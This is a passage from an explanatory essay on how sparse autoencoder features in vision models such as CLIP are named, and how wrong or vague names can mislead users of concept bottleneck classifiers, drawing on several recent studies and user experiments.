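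Gu and colleagues fed the edited pictures back into the image model to see whether the feature had changed as intended. The activation moved in the right direction in only 64.4% of cases for patch features, and in 87.0% for CLS features, where they steer many patch features at once. Errors in the reconstructions can come from either the SAE or the decoder. Poor reconstructions might explain why adding them lowered accuracy on ImageNet with DINOv3 from 74.7% to 71.4%. A striking change in one picture is thus weak evidence about a patch feature unless the same change appears in several pictures and the activation changes with it.

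### Features that the benchmark excludes

Gu and colleagues chose their 1,000 features after removing those that were active too often and those with more than 20% of their activation on the background. The paper gives the limit for frequent features as 0.1% of images in one place and as an activation frequency of 1% in another. A feature for the top row of patches exceeds both limits, because it is active on every image and, in a 16 × 16 grid, on 16 of 256 patches, or 6.25%.

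The benchmark couldn't test such a feature even without the filter, because the feature's activation barely differs between the two images of any pair. It therefore can't show whether a sentence or a set of images explains the feature better. A fair test would have the reader choose which of two patches from the same image has the higher activation. A reader given the phrase "top row" should then be right almost every time, while crops of skies and ceilings could easily mislead the reader.

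"Elsewhere" features probably fail the background filter, although they seem to matter a great deal. When Gu and colleagues traced three CLS features for birds back to patch features, the same "Elsewhere" feature ranked first each time. (On closer inspection, it is not quite inactive on the bird, only weaker there than on the background.)

Blur, grain and compression usually affect the background as well as the object, so the filter probably removes many features that respond to them too. A test of these features could use two copies of the same photograph, saved at different quality settings, and compare whether the words "JPEG artifacts" or a set of example images better help a reader predict which copy makes the feature fire. Both copies would show the same subject, so a reader couldn't succeed by recognising a tern. None of these studies ran that test. The closest result is the "low quality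 photo" description from 2020, which applied to clusters of whole images and was tested in an easy comparison with random pictures.

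## What wrong names do to users of named classifiers

Outside of experiments, people mostly see a feature's name in a list of reasons for a classifier's decision, where they can't tell how well it fits. Rao and colleagues built a classifier of this kind, a concept bottleneck model, from the CLIP dictionary they had named by nearest word. It gives each class c the score

score(c) = Σ w(c, i) · zᵢ

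where zᵢ is feature i's activation in the image, w(c, i) is a learned weight, and the sum runs over all features. The explanation of a decision lists the features with the largest products w(c, i) · zᵢ under their assigned names.

The classifier doesn't use the names in this calculation, so shuffling all 8,192 of them would leave every prediction the same. On ImageNet, it was right 72.9% of the time, almost as often as a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's output (73.3%). The features therefore contain the necessary information, but the accuracy is no evidence that their names are right.

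### A toaster in the junkyard

For one photograph of a junkyard, the reasons included "corrosion" and "abandoned", but also "toaster". Rao and colleagues attribute the last to the corroded surface in the picture. For a glacier, the reasons included "alps" and "everest", which they take as a sign that the classifier also considers what a scene looks like. They didn't test either reading. If both are right, a user who trusts the names could make several mistakes:

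| | "toaster" for a junkyard | "everest" for a glacier |
|---|---|---|
| What the feature may respond to | corroded metal | steep, snowy mountains |
| Wrong belief | the picture shows discarded kitchen appliances | the model has recognised a particular mountain |
| Wrong prediction | a yard with only rusty cars would leave the feature inactive | a glacier in Patagonia would leave the feature inactive |
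| Harmful edit | removing the feature because toasters are irrelevant to junkyards | removing the feature as a geographical bias |

"Toaster" is probably the less dangerous name, because anyone can see that the photograph shows no toaster. "Everest" is harder to dismiss, because the photograph shows snow and rock and few people could say which mountain it is.

A name can also fit a feature's top images but be misleading for a particular picture. For example, a feature named "plane" was active on a picture of an airport terminal. Rao and colleagues suspect that CLIP has learned to associate planes with terminals, so a feature for planes can respond to their usual surroundings. A user would wrongly conclude that the picture contains a plane, and a longer word list would not prevent this.

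Wrong names may be common. In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman and colleagues (2025) repeated the original work and found that many active features seemed misaligned with their names. Their proposed alternative for aligning features with names made the concepts more interpretable in a user study but slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy.

### Sorting features by name alone

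The best evidence that names can be good enough comes from Waterbirds-100, a dataset designed to teach classifiers a shortcut. In the training images, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water. The test images include landbirds over water and waterbirds over land, which a classifier that relies on the background misclassifies.

Rao and colleagues trained their classifier on this task, kept only the five features with the largest weights for each class, and sorted these ten by their names:

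| Class | Bird | Not a bird |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | sparrow, parrot, crow | forest, clic |
| Waterbird | gull, ducks | landing, beach, canoeing |

They then removed one group or the other, without retraining. The table shows the accuracy in percent:

| Features kept | All test images | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 98.6 | 93.3 |
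| Bird names only | 89.4 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| Other names only | 60.8 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 95.0 | 85.8 |

Keeping only the bird names raised accuracy on the two difficult groups by 15.3 and 13.8 points and lowered it by less than two points on the others. The opposite edit reduced accuracy on both difficult groups to well below the 50% expected from guessing. So the names were accurate enough for someone to use them to improve the classifier.

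But this task didn't need precise names, because the editor only had to decide whether each one referred to a bird. If the "parrot" feature actually responds to any colourful songbird, the edit is still right even though the name is wrong. The nearest-word rule also works best for subjects like birds and landscapes.

Two of the ten names suggest what might happen with poorly aligned features. "Clic" refers to nothing visible, and "landing" could mean a jetty or a duck touching down on a lake. Both features were in the second group, and the researchers removed each group as a whole, so we can't tell whether removing these two helped or hurt. Someone editing a classifier that relies on features for blur or for the edge of the frame might face a list of names like "clic".

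Even accurate names don't guarantee a good edit. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to remove irrelevant concepts from two other kinds of bottleneck model trained on Waterbirds. After the removals, worst-group accuracy fell from 25.8% to 13.9% on average for the model that presented its concepts as words, with large differences between sessions. It rose from 71.9% to 74.4% for the model that presented each concept as image patches.

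The models differ in more than the images, so the images may not explain the result. The first had only about 10 to 30 concepts and the second 100 to 200, and Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the first had too few concepts left. When they retrained it in the ordinary way, it picked up new background concepts such as "water" and "bamboo". Worst-group accuracy reached 51.9% only after they also reweighted and altered the training images to weaken the link between background and class. None of these concepts were SAE features.

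### Dependencies that labels reveal or hide

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues looked for features that influence CLIP's decisions in unexpected ways. They compared images with class names and estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the similarity y between the two:

Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the feature's activation, and the derivative measures how quickly y changes with it. Their product approximates how much setting the feature to zero would lower y. For each class, they computed the mean and standard deviation of Rⱼ over images in the class. They then took images from other classes that CLIP matched strongly with the class name, and flagged every feature whose Rⱼ was more than three standard deviations above its mean.

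They inspected the flagged features by hand and attributed 76 failures to words with several meanings, 78 to compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 to writing in the image and 57 to misleading visual correlations.

Flagging these cases didn't require the features' labels, and some labels would have hidden them. For example, CLIP confuses the two meanings of "crane", so a feature for construction machines can raise the score of the bird. If that feature is named "crane", the name is correct and looks like an excellent reason to choose the class "crane", so users can only see the error by looking at the images.

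In a medical example, two feature labels named a color but not where it appeared in the image. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the output of a CLIP model for skin images. Two of the most influential features for "not melanoma" were labeled "shades of red" and "shades of pink". Their top images suggested that they represent a reddish background. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other images rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

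The label "shades of red" gives the colour but omits the important detail, its location. Redness in the lesion itself can be a legitimate sign of melanoma, so a doctor might well accept the feature. The label "reddish skin around the lesion" would have been a better warning.

The researchers then trained a new classifier after adding random variation along the direction of the red feature. Extra red lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The feature's label was as accurate as before, but the feature now counted as evidence for melanoma, so a user who remembered it as evidence against melanoma would be wrong.

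### What user studies have measured

No published study seems to have compared how well people predict or repair a classifier when they are given correct names, wrong names or no names for vision SAE features. The harm described so far is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

The closest evidence concerns concepts that are named correctly but that a model detects in the wrong images. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Some worked alone, some saw the model's prediction, some also saw which of six concepts (such as "striped chest") it had detected, and some could switch these concepts on or off and watch the prediction change.

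Participants were right 73% of the time when working alone, 79% with only the prediction, 82% with concepts, and 83% with editable concepts. The differences between the three kinds of support were not statistically significant. Participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones, but about a third of those who could edit never did.

In an exploratory analysis, Bogani and colleagues looked at cases where the model's prediction was correct but some detected concepts were not. Each additional error multiplied the odds of following the prediction by 0.72 among people who couldn't edit, but made almost no difference among those who could. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042), and the effect in the first group wasn't significant on its own, so this is weak evidence that visible errors make people reject correct predictions.

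A wrong name could have the same effect, because a user who sees "toaster" and no toaster can't tell whether the model has misdetected something or the name is wrong. Editing seemed to offer protection in this study, but it may be a risk when names are wrong. Switching off a concept corrects the evidence if the model has wrongly detected a striped chest, but if "toaster" is a wrong name for corroded metal, switching it off removes correct evidence.

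Vague names could also be a problem. The other study used fraudulent emails and concepts such as "operational tone". Two of the researchers agreed on only 74% of these concept labels, compared with 90% for the birds. Accuracy was higher when people edited at least one concept for sparrows (88% against 79%), but not for emails (82% against 83%). The tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the concepts alone, and people who choose to edit may be more careful.

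### Hiding or removing features without a good name

The simplest precaution is to withhold a name when its alignment score is too low. The classifier can still use the feature, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the explanation becomes incomplete. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a picture gets a junkyard score of 10, made up as follows:

| Feature | Contribution to "junkyard" |
|---|---|
| "corrosion" | 4 |
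| "car" | 2 |
| Unnamed feature A | 3 |
| Unnamed feature B | 1 |

An explanation that lists only the named features accounts for 60% of the score, and a user who isn't told this will think the explanation is complete. Adding a line such as "unnamed features: 4" easily solves that problem.

Removing features A and B from the classifier makes the explanation complete, but the junkyard score drops to 6. If "car park" scores 7 from named features alone, the prediction changes to "car park". Retraining may restore accuracy by giving more weight to other features that carry some of the same information. The classifier could then depend on the same blur or background as before, through features whose names suggest something else.

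An alignment threshold also tends to hide the features that most need attention, such as the unlabelled neurons that linked oxen to palm trees and watermarks. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues therefore treat low alignment as a reason to inspect a feature that matters for the decision.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, propose to delete features that are hard to name and to steer. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP and used CLIP-Dissect to give each feature a name and a naming score. To measure steerability, they activated one feature at a time in a white image, asked a vision-language model for a one-word description, and computed how similar in meaning this word was to the feature's name. They then divided the features at the average of each score:

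| | Steering score below average | Steering score above average |
|---|---|---|
| Naming score below average | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Naming score above average | 19.9% | 18.8% |

The 18.8% figure for features that are good in both respects depends on the cutoffs, so it may be less alarming than it sounds. A cutoff at the average divides any dictionary into better and worse features, even if they are all good or all bad.

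Kulkarni and colleagues describe the 25.0% of features in the upper right as abstract or composite, without a clear meaning. But the steering score compares the output with the assigned name, so these names matched the features' effects better than average. A threshold on the naming score alone would discard over 16,000 such features. For the 19.9% in the lower left, the name fits the images comparatively well but not the effect, so a user who strengthens one of these features may not get the output its name describes.

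Their method adds the two scores, keeps the 30,000 features with the highest sums and deletes the rest. The deletion makes the reconstruction worse, so they train a small additional network to compensate, with one unit for each word on a user's list that the remaining features don't cover. The average naming score rose from 0.154 to 0.244, mostly because of the deletion, since the features they kept already averaged 0.238.

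The additional units can represent only what is on the list, so they are unlikely to replace features for position or texture. Such scores are also most likely to remove these features, although a model may depend on them, as Mannes and colleagues found for position features. Kulkarni and colleagues tested their method on image description and image generation, so the harm to a classifier is still unknown.

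### Adding evidence or naming fewer features

Showing images beside the name keeps every feature and makes some errors obvious. A panel of corroded surfaces would show that "toaster" is wrong, and pictures of construction machines would reveal the wrong kind of "crane". Gu and colleagues' tests suggest that images help most where the differences are subtle. But images take longer to review, since an explanation with ten features and nine images each has 90 pictures. They also won't expose every wrong name, such as "lisbon" for bridges.

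Recording the kind of feature takes less space. "Colour, mostly outside the lesion" would have been more useful to a doctor than "shades of red", and "position: top row" is better than an arbitrary noun. But someone has to determine the kind first, and for most kinds other than position, that requires controlled changes to the images. A wrong category could also mislead people, as a wrong name does. Nobody seems to have tested whether such categories help users.

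Both measures are easier with fewer features. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) choose the features for a task before naming any of them. They start from an accurate but uninterpretable classifier and build a simpler model, repeatedly adding the SAE feature that best explains what the simpler model still gets wrong. The simpler model typically uses a few dozen features and is nearly as accurate as the original classifier.

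A feature without a good name can therefore stay if the task needs it. It then becomes practical to test each name on generated or edited images, for example to see whether a feature responds to colour or shape, and to have a person check the result. Stammer and colleagues recommend this human check even when the automatic tests succeed, because a perfectly named feature may still be a shortcut. In the Waterbirds test, for example, "beach" was probably a good name, but it was still right to remove the feature.

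### The name as a hypothesis

One could object that names don't need to be this accurate. Peng and colleagues argue in their position paper that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought of. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for it directly and no longer need the feature. If the feature was unreliable, they can see that by comparing it with the labels.

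In the junkyard example, this means asking people or a model to mark which photographs contain a toaster. If junkyards contain no more toasters than other places, the hypothesis fails, and the only harm from the wrong name is some wasted labelling. Peng and colleagues' examples are mostly about text, but the argument works equally well for images if the user runs the test. Someone who reads "toaster" in an explanation and has to decide whether to trust the classifier usually won't run it. Peng and colleagues themselves say that unreliable features directly harm detection and steering, where people act on the feature itself.

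The test also can't show what a misnamed feature responds to. Rejecting "toaster" doesn't lead a user to corroded metal, and searching the list of names for "rust" won't turn up the feature. A user can avoid this problem by searching with an image, selecting a rusty patch to see which features are active there, whatever their names are. Stevens and colleagues found the sand feature this way, by selecting sandy patches.
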